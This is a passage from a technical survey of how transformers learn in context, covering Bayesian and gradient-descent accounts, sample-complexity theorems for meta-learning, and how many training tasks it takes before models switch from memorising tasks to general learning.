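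4. Start again from the original context to obtain further slopes.

The slopes are approximate samples from the model's implicit posterior. Starting from an empty context gives samples from its implicit prior.

An exact Bayesian predictor shows why this works. In the running example, suppose the first sampled label at x = 3 is 5.6 instead of the expected 4. The posterior mean of the slope rises from 1.33 to (8 + 16.8)/(6 + 9) = 1.65, and its variance falls to 1/15. Later labels then tend to fit the higher slope. The posterior mean converges to a different value in each sequence, and over many sequences these values follow N(8/6, 1/6), the posterior for the original context.

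The theoretical basis is de Finetti's theorem. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it doesn't change its probability. The theorem states that any infinite exchangeable sequence is equivalent to one produced by first drawing a hidden distribution at random and then drawing every item independently from it. Long-run frequencies or fitted slopes then reveal the hidden distribution.

Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to transformers trained on categorical draws, linear regression and Markov chains (sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before). For a regression model trained on only eight tasks, the recovered prior was concentrated around those eight rather than spread out like the normal distribution that generated them. Given a context from one of the training tasks, the recovered posterior closely matched the exact posterior for that eight-task prior.

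When the context came from a new task, the recovered posterior matched neither the exact posterior for the eight tasks nor the one for the normal distribution. The model may have followed neither posterior, or the recovery method may have failed. The method is valid only if the sequences the model generates are at least approximately exchangeable in the long run. An exact Bayesian predictor meets this condition, but a trained network may not. Aswadi and colleagues report that attempts to verify such conditions for TabPFN have been inconclusive because the tests need too many samples.

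### How the three accounts fit together

The Bayesian, gradient-descent and meta-learning accounts can all be true of the same network because they describe different things. The Bayesian account identifies the output that minimises the training loss. The gradient-descent account describes a procedure for computing an output, and the meta-learning account explains how training on many tasks gave the network such a procedure.

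On linear tasks with normal priors and noise, they agree. Gradient descent on the squared error plus the ridge penalty converges to the posterior mean, which is also the best output for squared loss. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, extend this agreement from the mean to the whole forecast, and from linear tasks to Gaussian processes. Their attention layers repeat the update

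u′(x) = (1 − ησ²) u(x) + η Σᵢ κ(xᵢ, x)(vᵢ − u(xᵢ))

for each input in the context and for the query. Here η is the step size, σ² the noise variance, and κ the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs, which is simply their product for lines with a standard normal slope. If the targets vᵢ are the labels, u at the query converges to the posterior mean. If they are the covariances between the examples and the query, it converges to the amount by which the context reduces the variance. The same layers run both calculations in parallel, after an initial layer has computed the covariances. For the running example with η = 0.1, they give:

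| Updates | Mean at x = 3 | Variance at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3.36 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 3.74 | 2.98 |
| 4 | 3.90 | 2.69 |
| limit | 4 | 2.5 |

Each update reduces the remaining error by 60%. An MLP then converts the mean and variance into probabilities for intervals of label values, as in a PFN. Kang and colleagues point out that their construction shows what a transformer can compute, but that ordinary training might not find it.

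The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts differ when a network has too few layers to reach the Bayesian answer. The posterior for a slope doesn't depend on how the inputs are distributed, so a Bayesian predictor would still work if the inputs were rescaled. The trained linear layers that Zhang and colleagues studied did not, and a fixed gradient step would be expected to fail in the same way. Panwar and colleagues suggest that small transformers resemble gradient descent because it may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference that their capacity allows.

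The accounts also differ in what they imply for longer contexts. The Bayesian answer is defined for every context length, but the largest stable step size in the update above shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n for typical inputs, where n is the number of examples. A network with a step size suited to its training contexts should therefore diverge on much longer ones. Kang and colleagues trained models on contexts of 64 to 128 examples and found that errors rose sharply outside this range. When they divided the attention scores by their sum, as softmax does, the models remained stable on contexts of 40 to 200 examples.

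When most coefficients are zero, by contrast, the Bayesian account is more accurate than the gradient descent account. Gradient descent on the squared error doesn't use this sparsity, but Garg and colleagues' transformer did, and it performed almost as well as Lasso. Lasso isn't the exact posterior mean for such tasks, so the Bayesian account implies that a large enough, well-trained transformer should do better than Lasso.

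The Bayesian optimum for a finite set of training tasks assigns zero probability to any other task. Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on enough tasks nevertheless solve new ones, which fits better with the idea that they have learned a general procedure.

### Is every predictor Bayesian for some prior?

One objection to the Bayesian account is that almost any predictor counts as Bayesian under some prior. In the running example, ridge regression with a penalty of 10 predicts 1.6, which is the posterior mean if the slopes have a prior variance of 0.1 instead of 1. Even a function that always returns zero is Bayesian under a prior that puts all its probability on a slope of zero. If researchers can choose the prior after seeing the predictions, agreement with Bayes' rule means very little.

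The Bayesian account avoids this problem when its prior is the distribution of training tasks, which researchers know in advance in these experiments. It then predicts 4 in the running example, and a network that returned 1.6 would be evidence against it. In the tests with different noise levels and wave frequencies, changing the training tasks likewise changed the network's predictions as the account requires. Predictive Monte Carlo also estimates the prior from the model's behaviour, so researchers can compare it with the training distribution.

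*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that this kind of agreement shows a trained model can approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks, but not that gradient training is itself Bayesian updating over the network's weights. The posterior in these experiments is over tasks rather than over weights.

Some predictors also aren't Bayesian under any prior. Under a Bayesian predictor's own probabilities, a new label changes its prediction by zero on average, because the current prediction already accounts for any expected change. Suppose the next example in the running context will be at x = 2. Ridge regression predicts a label of 8/3 there, and adding this pair leaves the slope at (8 + 16/3)/(6 + 4) = 4/3.

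A single gradient step of size 0.1 from zero fails this test. It gives a slope of 0.8, which predicts a label of 1.6 at x = 2. Adding that pair to the examples raises Σxᵢyᵢ from 8 to 11.2 and the slope to 1.12, even though the new label exactly matched the prediction. This rule is therefore not the posterior mean under any prior, provided that the choice of inputs carries no information about the slope.

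## How related training tasks cut the number of examples needed

Garg and colleagues' transformer needed about as many examples to learn a new linear function as least squares, which uses no other tasks. Training on other tasks had taught the transformer to learn from examples in its context, but hadn't reduced the number it needed below what least squares requires. Oko, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context*, note the same limitation in the theory of linear transformers, where one gradient step can't outperform solving the regression problem directly.

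In *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, Magen and Vardi (2025) apply a stricter criterion for meta-learning. They count the examples a trained model needs to reach a given accuracy on a new task and compare this with two baselines. A single-task learner is the best possible method that has only the new task's examples. An informed learner is the best possible method that also knows what the tasks have in common. A meta-learner must need fewer examples than the single-task learner, and an optimal one needs about as few as the informed learner.

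### Why a shared subspace helps

Suppose each task is a noiseless linear function y = w·x of d inputs. Finding the d coefficients generally takes d examples. But if every task's w lies in the same k-dimensional subspace, then w = Pa, where the d × k matrix P is the same for all tasks and only the k numbers in a vary. A learner that already knows P can solve for a with k examples.

For instance, suppose each task has two coefficients (d = 2) that are always equal, so one number determines both (k = 1). A single example with x = (1, 2) and y = 6 then gives w = (2, 2), which predicts 8 at x = (3, 1). A single-task learner can't rule out w = (6, 0), which predicts 18, or w = (0, 3), which predicts 3.

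Meta-training can store P in the network's weights because P doesn't change between tasks. Wakayama and Suzuki split the risk into a Bayes gap and a posterior variance. The shared subspace makes the posterior variance small, and training has to close the Bayes gap by learning P.

### Magen and Vardi's classifier

Magen and Vardi study tasks in which the inputs form two overlapping clouds, centred on μ and −μ:

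x = yμ + z

The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and z is standard normal noise in d dimensions. The vector μ has length R, the signal strength, and a random direction within a k-dimensional subspace shared by all tasks. Even if μ were known, the best classifier would mislabel 16% of queries at R = 1 and 2.3% at R = 2.

Their simplified transformer is one layer of linear attention with most of its weights fixed. Its prediction is the sign of

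( (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ )ᵀ W x

where the d × d matrix W is the only part that training changes. The average in brackets is an estimate of μ. Multiplied by the true label, the whole score equals

(μ + e/√n)ᵀ W (μ + e′)

where e and e′ are independent standard normal vectors. If W is the identity matrix, the signal in this score is R². The noise that depends on the context comes mainly from eᵀe′/√n, whose typical size is √(d/n). The signal exceeds it when n is larger than d/R⁴. If W instead projects onto the shared subspace, so that W = PPᵀ, only the noise within k dimensions remains. Its size is √(k/n), and k/R⁴ examples are enough.

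With k = 10, d = 1,000, R = 2 and 20 examples, the projection leaves the signal at 4 but cuts this noise from about 7.1 to 0.7, which lowers the error rate from about 29% to 3%. Without the projection, reaching 3% would take about 2,000 examples, which is d/k = 100 times as many.

Magen and Vardi prove that training leads to a W that performs almost as well as the projection. With T training tasks, and with probability at least 1 − δ over those tasks, the error rate on a new task is at most

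6 exp( −(c / log²(T/δ)) · min(1, √(TR²/dk)) · min(√k, R, √(nR⁴/k)) )

where c is an unspecified constant. If T is at least of order dk/R², a context of order k/R⁴ examples is enough for a small constant error, ignoring logarithms. Earlier lower bounds imply that a single-task learner needs at least order d/R⁴ and an informed learner at least order k/R⁴. The trained model therefore meets the criterion and is close to optimal. However, the bound is useful only if k and R exceed certain powers of logarithms. For the numbers above and c = 1 it is greater than 1, so they illustrate the scaling but not the guarantee.

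The proof starts from the fact that the score is linear in W, so gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the max-margin solution, the W with the smallest norm for which every training query has a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The projection PPᵀ, divided by roughly R², also satisfies this margin condition, so the norm of W is at most about √k/R². Averaging the conditions over the training tasks shows that the trace of W within the subspace is at least about k/R². A matrix with that norm can reach that trace only if it acts on the subspace roughly like a multiple of the identity, as PPᵀ does. W's large trace preserves the signal, and its small norm limits the noise. Magen and Vardi leave open whether W becomes exactly proportional to PPᵀ as the number of tasks grows.

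The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- The two clouds have the same spherical normal shape and opposite centres, and every centre lies exactly in the subspace.
- All training tasks have signal strength R. The new task may have a different one, which then replaces R in the required context length.
- Training changes only W, and gradient descent runs until its direction has converged.
- R² is at least a multiple of log(T/δ) and at most d divided by a multiple of log²(T/δ), and d is at least a multiple of log⁴(T/δ).
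- Each training task has at least order d/R² examples.

For k = 10, d = 1,000 and R = 2, training requires about 2,500 tasks with 250 examples each, ignoring constants and logarithms. A single-task learner needs on the order of d/R⁴ examples, or about 63. Each training task therefore has more than enough data to be learned separately, and training on related tasks saves examples only on new tasks.

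The training requirements grow with d when meta-learning saves many examples. Magen and Vardi describe them as independent of d because they can be written as k/s² tasks and 1/s² examples, where s = R/√d is the signal-to-noise ratio. But if s stays fixed as d grows, R grows with √d, and once R reaches about d^(1/4), a single-task learner needs only a constant number of examples, so meta-learning saves few.

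In experiments, a linear attention model trained on 20,000 tasks with d = 500 and k = 30 outperformed a support vector machine and plain averaging. It nearly matched averaging done after projection onto the true subspace.

### Nonlinear rules

Oko and colleagues prove a similar result for nonlinear regression. Their tasks are single-index models, y = σ(β·x) + noise, where σ is a polynomial of degree at most p, β lies in a shared k-dimensional subspace, and both vary between tasks. The network is an MLP followed by linear attention. One gradient step turns the MLP's weights towards the shared subspace, and exact minimisation of the loss then sets the attention weights. On a new task, the attention layer estimates each polynomial term's coefficient by averaging the product of that term and the label over the examples.

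The number of examples this takes doesn't depend on d. It grows as a power of k, with an exponent that depends on p, whereas any single-task learner needs at least on the order of d examples. But the exponent is large. The error bound contains the term √(k^(4p)/n), which for k = 8 and p = 4 falls below 1 only with more than 10¹⁴ examples, so the theorem guarantees an advantage over every single-task method only when d is enormous compared with k.

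The experiments are more encouraging. For k = 8 and p = 4, a 12-layer GPT-2-style model had almost the same error curve whether it had 16, 32 or 64 inputs. In another test, the model needed fewer examples than kernel ridge regression or a two-layer network trained on the context alone.

Meta-training needs most of the data, because the number of tasks required grows as a power of d. The power depends on the information exponent of σ, which is the lowest degree with a non-zero coefficient when σ is written in Hermite polynomials (z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on). When the low-degree terms are missing, simple correlations between inputs and labels carry no information about β.

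In this model the features are fixed after training, and Oko and colleagues asked whether a transformer could also learn features from the context. *Nonlinear Transformers Can Perform Inference-Time Feature Learning* (Nishikawa, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can. Its models need fewer examples than the lower bound for methods that use only correlations with the labels, because softmax attention also transforms the labels nonlinearly. For example, σ(z) = z³ − 3z has information exponent 3, but cubing the labels reduces it to 1. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025) uses the term "generative exponent" for the lowest exponent that such a transformation can achieve, and studies the same problem for an architecture without attention. *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025) aims for a context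 length that depends only on k and the generative exponent, but its method updates weights on the new task, which goes beyond in-context learning as defined here.

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) removes the shared subspace, so the tasks have only σ in common, and compares two one-layer models. The first applies fixed nonlinear features before linear attention and needs on the order of dʲ examples to learn the degree-j part of σ. The second applies attention to the raw inputs, then a learned nonlinear function, and can use all parts of σ once the context has on the order of d examples. For a cubic σ and d = 1,000, the first model needs on the order of 10⁹ examples and the second 10³. But order d is also the lower limit for a single-task learner, so even the second model doesn't show the kind of saving that a shared subspace allows. The result also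 requires σ to have a linear part.

### Smooth functions and general families

Polynomials have a fixed number of coefficients. Nonparametric regression assumes only that the function is smooth to some degree α. For functions of d inputs, the best worst-case squared error that any single-task method can achieve falls as n^(−2α/(2α+d)). Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, prove that a deep network followed by one linear attention layer can match this rate. Ignoring logarithms, the error is at most of order

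m^(−2α/d) + m/n + m²/T

for m learned features, n examples and T training tasks. The terms come from using finitely many features, from estimating their coefficients in the context, and from learning the attention weights in training.

Meta-learning reduces the number of examples needed only if it beats the single-task rate. Kim and colleagues show such a gain under the assumption that every task combines the same unknown basis functions, whose smoothness τ is lower than α. A single-task learner's error then falls only as n^(−2τ/(2τ+d)), but a transformer that has learned the basis from enough tasks recovers the faster rate n^(−2α/(2α+d)). With d = 4, τ = 2 and α = 4, the transformer needs 1,000 times as many examples to reduce its error by a factor of 100, while the single-task learner needs 10,000 times as many. The number of training tasks T must then grow as n^(7/3). Kim and colleagues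 also prove that no meta-learning method can reach the faster rate with too few training tasks.

*Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) achieves the single-task rate for smooth functions with a network whose size grows only as log n, according to a comparison in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (Shi, Lai and colleagues, 2026).

Shi and colleagues drop the assumption of a shared basis. They count how many representative functions, or anchors, are needed for every task in a family to be within distance r of at least one anchor. If this number grows as r^(−D) as r shrinks, the family has dimension D, even if nobody can write down its parameters. The transformer uses the context to estimate each anchor's distance from the current task and weights the anchor by exp(−M · distance²), where M is a constant. It then takes the weighted average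 of the anchors' values at the query.

In the running example, suppose the anchors are lines with slopes 1, 1.5 and 2. Their mean squared errors on the two points are 1, 0.125 and 0.5. With M = 4, the weights are 2%, 80% and 18%, and the prediction at x = 3 is 4.7. These weights are also the posterior probabilities of the three lines if the lines are equally likely beforehand and the noise has variance 1/4.

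Shi and colleagues construct a softmax transformer with three blocks that approximates this procedure. For functions with smoothness α ≤ 1, noiseless labels and inputs of dimension dₓ, the error after training is at most of order

n^(−1/3) + (n²/T)^(2/(q+2)), with q = D + 3dₓ/α

ignoring logarithms. With enough training tasks, the rate no longer depends on the dimensions. But n^(−1/3) is faster than the usual single-task rate only if dₓ > 4α, and that rate allows for noisy labels. The number of training tasks can also be very large. For D = 2, dₓ = 5 and α = 1, it must grow roughly as n^5.2 to keep the second term from dominating.

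Their experiment tests the meta-learning criterion more directly. Quadratic functions of five inputs have 21 coefficients, but the researchers chose test tasks from a hidden two-dimensional subspace of these functions. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Examples | Transformer trained on all quadratics | Transformer trained on the subspace | Ridge regression on 21 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
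| 4 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.478 |
| 16 | 0.355 | 0.017 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.267 | 0.016 | 0.038 |

Training on related tasks explains why the specialised transformer needed fewer examples, since the transformer trained on all quadratics did no better than ridge regression when given more than four. The specialised transformer still did much worse than the informed learner, which could solve for two coefficients exactly from two noiseless examples.

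Most of these theorems assume that training finds the best weights:

| Source | What the tasks share | Architecture | Result for a new task | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magen and Vardi | subspace of class centres | linear attention | order k/R⁴ examples | gradient descent analysed |
| Oko and colleagues | subspace of directions | MLP, then linear attention | a power of k examples | analysed in two separate stages |
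| Gu and colleagues | nonlinear function σ | linear attention, then a learned function | order d examples | best weights assumed |
| Kim and colleagues | basis functions | deep network, then linear attention | error n^(−2α/(2α+d)) | best weights assumed |
| Shi and colleagues | low-dimensional family | three softmax blocks | error n^(−1/3) | best weights assumed |

### Stability and the value of long training contexts

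Li and colleagues ask how close a network trained on a limited number of contexts comes to the best learning algorithm it could represent. They too assume that training minimises the loss on those contexts. The n predictions from one training context are not independent, because each example affects all later ones.

The proof requires stability, meaning that replacing one of m examples changes the expected loss by at most K/m, for some constant K. Ridge regression typically meets this condition, but if a rule copies the nearest example's label, replacing one example can change its prediction completely, however long the context is. When the stability condition holds, the excess loss on the training tasks is of order √(C/(nT)), ignoring logarithms, where T is the number of training tasks, n is the number of examples in each, and C is roughly the number of weights. New tasks add a term of order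 √(C/T), which longer contexts don't reduce.

Li and colleagues prove that softmax transformers with L layers are stable if their weights are bounded, with K proportional to

((1 + G)e^G)^L

where G limits how sharply attention can focus on one example. For G = 1 and 12 layers, this is about 670 million, so the guarantee has no force for contexts of ordinary length. In experiments, however, the predictions of GPT-2-style models did become more stable as contexts grew.

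The bounds help explain why training on every prediction in a context is useful. When Li and colleagues trained a model on only 10 of the 40 positions in each context, it failed to learn linear regression even at those positions. The bounds don't show that the network needs fewer examples than a single-task learner, because they don't compare the two.

The dependence on C appears too pessimistic. In linear regression experiments, the error on new tasks depended on T/d² and hardly changed when the number of weights varied by a factor of up to 64. On the order of d tasks would be enough to estimate how the coefficients vary between tasks, so the transformers seem to have used their training tasks inefficiently.

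## How many training tasks it takes to get a general learner

A network trained on a finite set of tasks can lower its loss by storing those tasks in its weights instead of learning a procedure that works on new ones. Kirsch and colleagues distinguish three outcomes of meta-training. In task memorisation, the network labels inputs from the training tasks correctly straight away, and examples don't improve its predictions. In task identification, it uses examples to work out which training task it has been given, so they improve its predictions only on the training tasks and very similar ones. In general learning, examples also improve its predictions on tasks that differ from all the training tasks.

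Suppose the only training tasks were lines with slopes of −1, 0 and 1. For the context (1, 2), (2, 3), with noise of variance 1, Bayes' rule gives the slope of 1 a probability of 99.6%, so a network that identifies which training task it is seeing would predict 2.99 at x = 3. Ridge regression predicts 4.0. If the true slope is 1.6, adding more examples moves the ridge prediction towards 4.8, but the network's prediction stays near 3.

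### Thousands of tasks from one set of images

Like Mittal and colleagues, Kirsch and colleagues generated tasks from MNIST by scrambling the pixels with a random matrix for each task and permuting the ten labels. They then trained transformers on different numbers of these tasks and compared their accuracy on the first and last images of a sequence.

With few tasks, accuracy didn't change within a sequence, which is possible because a model can identify the matrix from a scrambled image alone. With more tasks, accuracy rose within a sequence, but only for training tasks. Once there were at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks and the model was large enough, accuracy also rose on new scramblings of MNIST and on scrambled Fashion MNIST images. A control network that received single images without context could fit only as many tasks as its size allowed, and it never handled new ones.

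Near the transition from storing tasks to learning a general solution, the outcome depended on the random seed. Kirsch and colleagues trained a small transformer 32 times for each number of tasks, and almost all the final losses fell into two clusters. In the first, the loss rose with the number of tasks, as one would expect if the network was storing them. The second appeared at about 6,000 tasks and contained runs that had found a general solution with a lower loss. With more tasks, every run ended in the second cluster.

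The table shows the percentage of correct labels after 99 examples. All the meta-learners trained only on scrambled MNIST, and guessing would give 10%.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.7 | 62.2 | 19.4 |
| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 70.3 | 50.8 | 14.8 |
| MAML | 53.7 | 48.4 | 17.4 |
| LSTM | 25.4 | 28.1 | 12.1 |
| VSML | 79.0 | 68.5 | 24.1 |

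VSML, an earlier method by Kirsch and Schmidhuber, shares weights between many small LSTMs so that the order of the inputs and labels makes no difference. The transformer came close to VSML's performance without this built-in symmetry. The comparison with SGD is less impressive than it looks, because SGD used each example only once and its best version was a network with no hidden layer. The transformer's procedure is general in that it works on unfamiliar data, but its 19.4% accuracy on CIFAR10 is poor. When Kirsch and colleagues replaced the raw pixels with features from a network trained on ImageNet, accuracy rose to about 45%.

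They attribute the LSTM's poor results mainly to its small state, which holds everything the network can carry forward from the examples. This LSTM had 256 hidden units, while each image consisted of 3,072 numbers. A transformer's state, its stored keys and values, grows with the context. Across several architectures, models with similar state sizes performed similarly even when they had very different numbers of weights. But larger LSTMs were also harder to train, so state size may not be the only reason for the gap.

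More tasks also made training harder by lengthening the plateau before the loss fell. In one run with 2¹⁶ tasks, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. A network trained for at most 50,000 steps could therefore fail to generalise because it had too many tasks. Larger batches shortened the plateau, and using the same label permutation for part of every batch removed it. The network first memorised this easy part and then learned the general procedure.

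### A threshold in linear regression

With images, nobody knows the best possible predictor. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used linear functions of eight inputs, for which exact formulas exist. They drew T weight vectors from a standard normal distribution and trained a transformer on those T tasks only, with new inputs and noise in every sequence. The best predictor for the T tasks uses the weight vector

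Σₜ pₜwₜ, with pₜ proportional to exp( −Σᵢ(yᵢ − wₜ·xᵢ)² / 2σ² )

where σ² is the noise variance. This is the calculation in the example with three slopes. The best predictor for all tasks from the normal distribution is ridge regression with a penalty of σ².

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the first predictor, which is optimal on those tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, the transformer's predictions moved towards ridge regression. The first predictor also approaches ridge regression as its stored tasks fill the space, but much more slowly.

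Raventós and colleagues looked for a sharp threshold by keeping the tasks fixed and increasing the number of training sequences from 128 million. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, more training eventually made the transformer less like ridge regression, but with 2¹⁵ or more tasks, it made the transformer more like ridge regression. The threshold is therefore the number of tasks above which more data from the same tasks helps with new tasks instead of hurting.

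Raventós and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the transformer stored all the tasks imprecisely. They replaced each stored vector in the formula with a normal distribution around it and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this modified formula.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, reaching about 2¹⁶ tasks for 32 inputs. This is much slower than the exponential growth in the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible weight vectors. Weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights during training, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. A smaller model had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. Widening the main model did not raise its threshold.

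The number of tasks is only one measure of diversity. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces the tasks come from. It proves that diverse training can let a model generalise to regions where the training distribution has zero density, so the directions the tasks span matter as well as their number.

### Why "non-Bayesian"?

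For T training tasks, the Bayesian forecast, which has the lowest possible training loss, is the weighted average above, not ridge regression. Above the threshold, the transformer departed from this forecast, which gave it a higher loss on the training tasks but a lower loss on new ones. Raventós and colleagues call this behavior non-Bayesian with respect to the training distribution, although ridge regression is Bayesian for a normal prior.

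Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reply that whether a network is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. They apply Bayes' rule to the choice between two predictors as well as to the choice between tasks. The memorising predictor M assumes that the context comes from a training task, and the generalising predictor G assumes that it comes from the wider distribution. Despite its name, M identifies tasks from the context in their regression experiments, so it corresponds to identification in Kirsch and colleagues' terms. After an amount of training N, the logarithm of the odds of M against G is

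γN^(1−α) · (L_G − L_M) − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

where L is a predictor's average loss on the training tasks and K its complexity. The network's output is then an average of the two predictors, weighted by their probabilities. If the logarithm of the odds is −2, for example, M has a weight of 12%.

The first term favours M because M fits the training tasks better. The second favours G because M has to store every task. Complexity in this sense is the length of the shortest program for a predictor, which can't be computed, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it by compressing the predictor's code and data. Early in training the second term dominates, and as N grows the first can overtake it. With more tasks, this takes longer because K_M is larger. The odds are even when

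N = [ log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ(L_G − L_M)) ]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the difference in complexity would make the switch take four times as long.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to part of the data from 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks, and repeated this for many model and task settings. For linear regression, the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions, including in conditions they hadn't used for fitting. The reply therefore doesn't rest only on choosing a convenient prior afterwards. But they assumed the preference for simplicity and the form of the learning curve instead of deriving them. The size of compressed code is also only a rough measure of how complex something is for a transformer. In three classification settings, the formula worked only after they multiplied the estimated size of G's code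 by five.

The two papers largely agree about the behaviour. Raventós and colleagues are right that the training distribution alone doesn't explain it. The reply adds a second prior, over predictors, which comes from the network and its training rather than from the tasks.

### Competing learning speeds

A network may generalise simply because it can't store any more tasks. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, tested this on a simpler problem. They generated T random vectors and labelled each 1 or −1. Every context contained n labelled vectors, including a copy of the query. The network could either store the T labels in its MLP or use attention to find the copy and read off its label. Only the second method works for new vectors. With 100 labelled vectors per context, a one-layer transformer switched from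 storing to copying when T reached about 10,000, and the runs near the threshold again fell into two clusters.

One proposed explanation for the switch comes from a model in which attention and the MLP contribute separately to the prediction. Attention initially learns at a rate proportional to c/n, where c is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. This average starts at ½ and falls as the MLP memorises the labels, which leaves less error for attention to correct and slows its learning. If the MLP finishes memorising first, the network never learns to copy.

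Without any memorisation, learning to copy would take a time of about

n√(2π) · e^(−b₀)

where b₀ is the small initial strength with which attention matches identical vectors. Nguyen and Reddy measured the MLP's memorisation time separately and found that it grew as T^0.7. Setting the two times equal gives a threshold proportional to

(n · e^(−b₀))^(1/0.7)

Doubling the context length n should therefore multiply the threshold by about 2.7. In the original transformer, the threshold grew as n^1.41, close to the predicted n^1.43. The formula also explains the two clusters, because small differences in b₀ determine which process finishes first. Raising b₀ by 0.1 lowers the threshold by about 13%.

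Given enough time, the MLP could memorise up to 50,000 vectors, five times the number at the threshold, so limited capacity doesn't explain the switch in this network. Nguyen and Reddy don't rule out that capacity matters in other networks, and their theory includes a case in which the MLP never finishes memorising and the network always learns to copy.

### An exact result for linear attention

In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) calculated the transition for one layer of linear attention on linear regression. They let the number of inputs d go to infinity, with the context length and the number of tasks T growing in proportion to d. The number of training contexts grows in proportion to d² because the layer has roughly d² weights to learn.

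They measured generalisation by the difference between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. For noiseless labels with variance 1, long contexts and ample training data, the difference is

1 − T/d if T < d, and 0 if T > d

A geometric argument leads to the same answer. With 100 inputs and 50 tasks, the task vectors span half of the dimensions. On average, half of a new task's squared length lies outside that span, where the layer has learned nothing from training, so the difference is 0.5. Once the training tasks span every direction, the layer can handle a new task. An estimator that only averages stored tasks would need a number of tasks exponential in the number of inputs, d.

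Some steps in the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agree with the results. In a two-block softmax transformer, the difference also fell towards zero near or somewhat below T = d.

For eight inputs, this theory puts the transition at eight tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues found it at about 16,000. Both thresholds grow in proportion to the number of inputs, but the second is about 2,000 times larger. One reason is that a layer of linear attention can't represent the predictor that averages stored tasks, so it can't memorise the tasks accurately. The amount of training may also matter, because Lu and colleagues trained their softmax models for 20 inputs on 4,000 different contexts, which may have been too few to learn the individual tasks well. The two papers also measure different things, since a model that performs about equally well on new and old tasks may stop doing so with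 more training.

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) reports that the gap between performance on training tasks and new tasks narrows similarly for nonlinear functions. Training on more tasks made the model with fixed features better on new tasks but worse on the training tasks. For the model that learns a nonlinear function, more tasks mainly improved performance on new tasks.

### When general learning disappears

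A network that has learned to use its context can later lose the ability. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each context contained three labelled examples of the query's class, and every class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the context or remember it. To test whether it was copying, they randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two classes in each test sequence. Accuracy on this test rose and later declined, even though the training loss kept falling. Most of the runs lasted 50 million steps, while an earlier study with the same setup had stopped after 500,000, before accuracy peaked.

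Making the models deeper didn't prevent the decline. More classes slowed it, as did a moderately uneven distribution in which some classes were common and many were rare. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds the same dependence on diversity in theory and simulations. With few tasks, test loss rises during training while training loss falls, but with many tasks both fall.

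Singh and colleagues found that regularisation with a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline, whereas in Nguyen and Reddy's theory such a penalty causes it. In that theory, the MLP continues to memorise very slowly after the network has learned to copy. This gradually makes copying unnecessary, and the penalty then shrinks the attention weights that do it. Without a penalty on those weights, copying persists. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that a penalty on the whole network has mixed effects because it also acts on the MLP.

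Copying may give way to a hybrid strategy that uses both the weights and the context, rather than to pure memory. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found such a hybrid in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. It competes with in-context learning but shares some of its circuits, and in their setup in-context learning could emerge quickly only because the hybrid was slowly developing at the same time. This conflicts with Nguyen and Reddy's assumption that the two parts of the network are largely independent. The researchers also used this finding to design a setup in which in-context learning persisted.

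Researchers disagree about whether training on enough tasks makes general learning permanent. Raventós and colleagues trained small models for two million steps. With few tasks, the models first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, but above the threshold number of tasks they kept approaching it. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that models above the threshold also approach the memorising predictor, and do so faster. For example, if a model's distance to ridge regression falls from 4 to 3 while its distance to the memorising predictor falls from 8 to 5, it has become more like both, but its relative position has shifted towards memorising. They expect these models to switch to memorising eventually. For their runs with the most tasks, this is an extrapolation, and under their own formula the switch could take arbitrarily long when the two predictors have nearly the same loss.

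### Where the explanations agree and differ

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive both the threshold and the later decline from the amount of data, without fitting any parameters. Their training documents come from T topics, each of which is a probability distribution over V words. The general predictor for a new topic estimates the probability of the next word as

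(number of times the word has occurred + 1) / (number of words so far + V)

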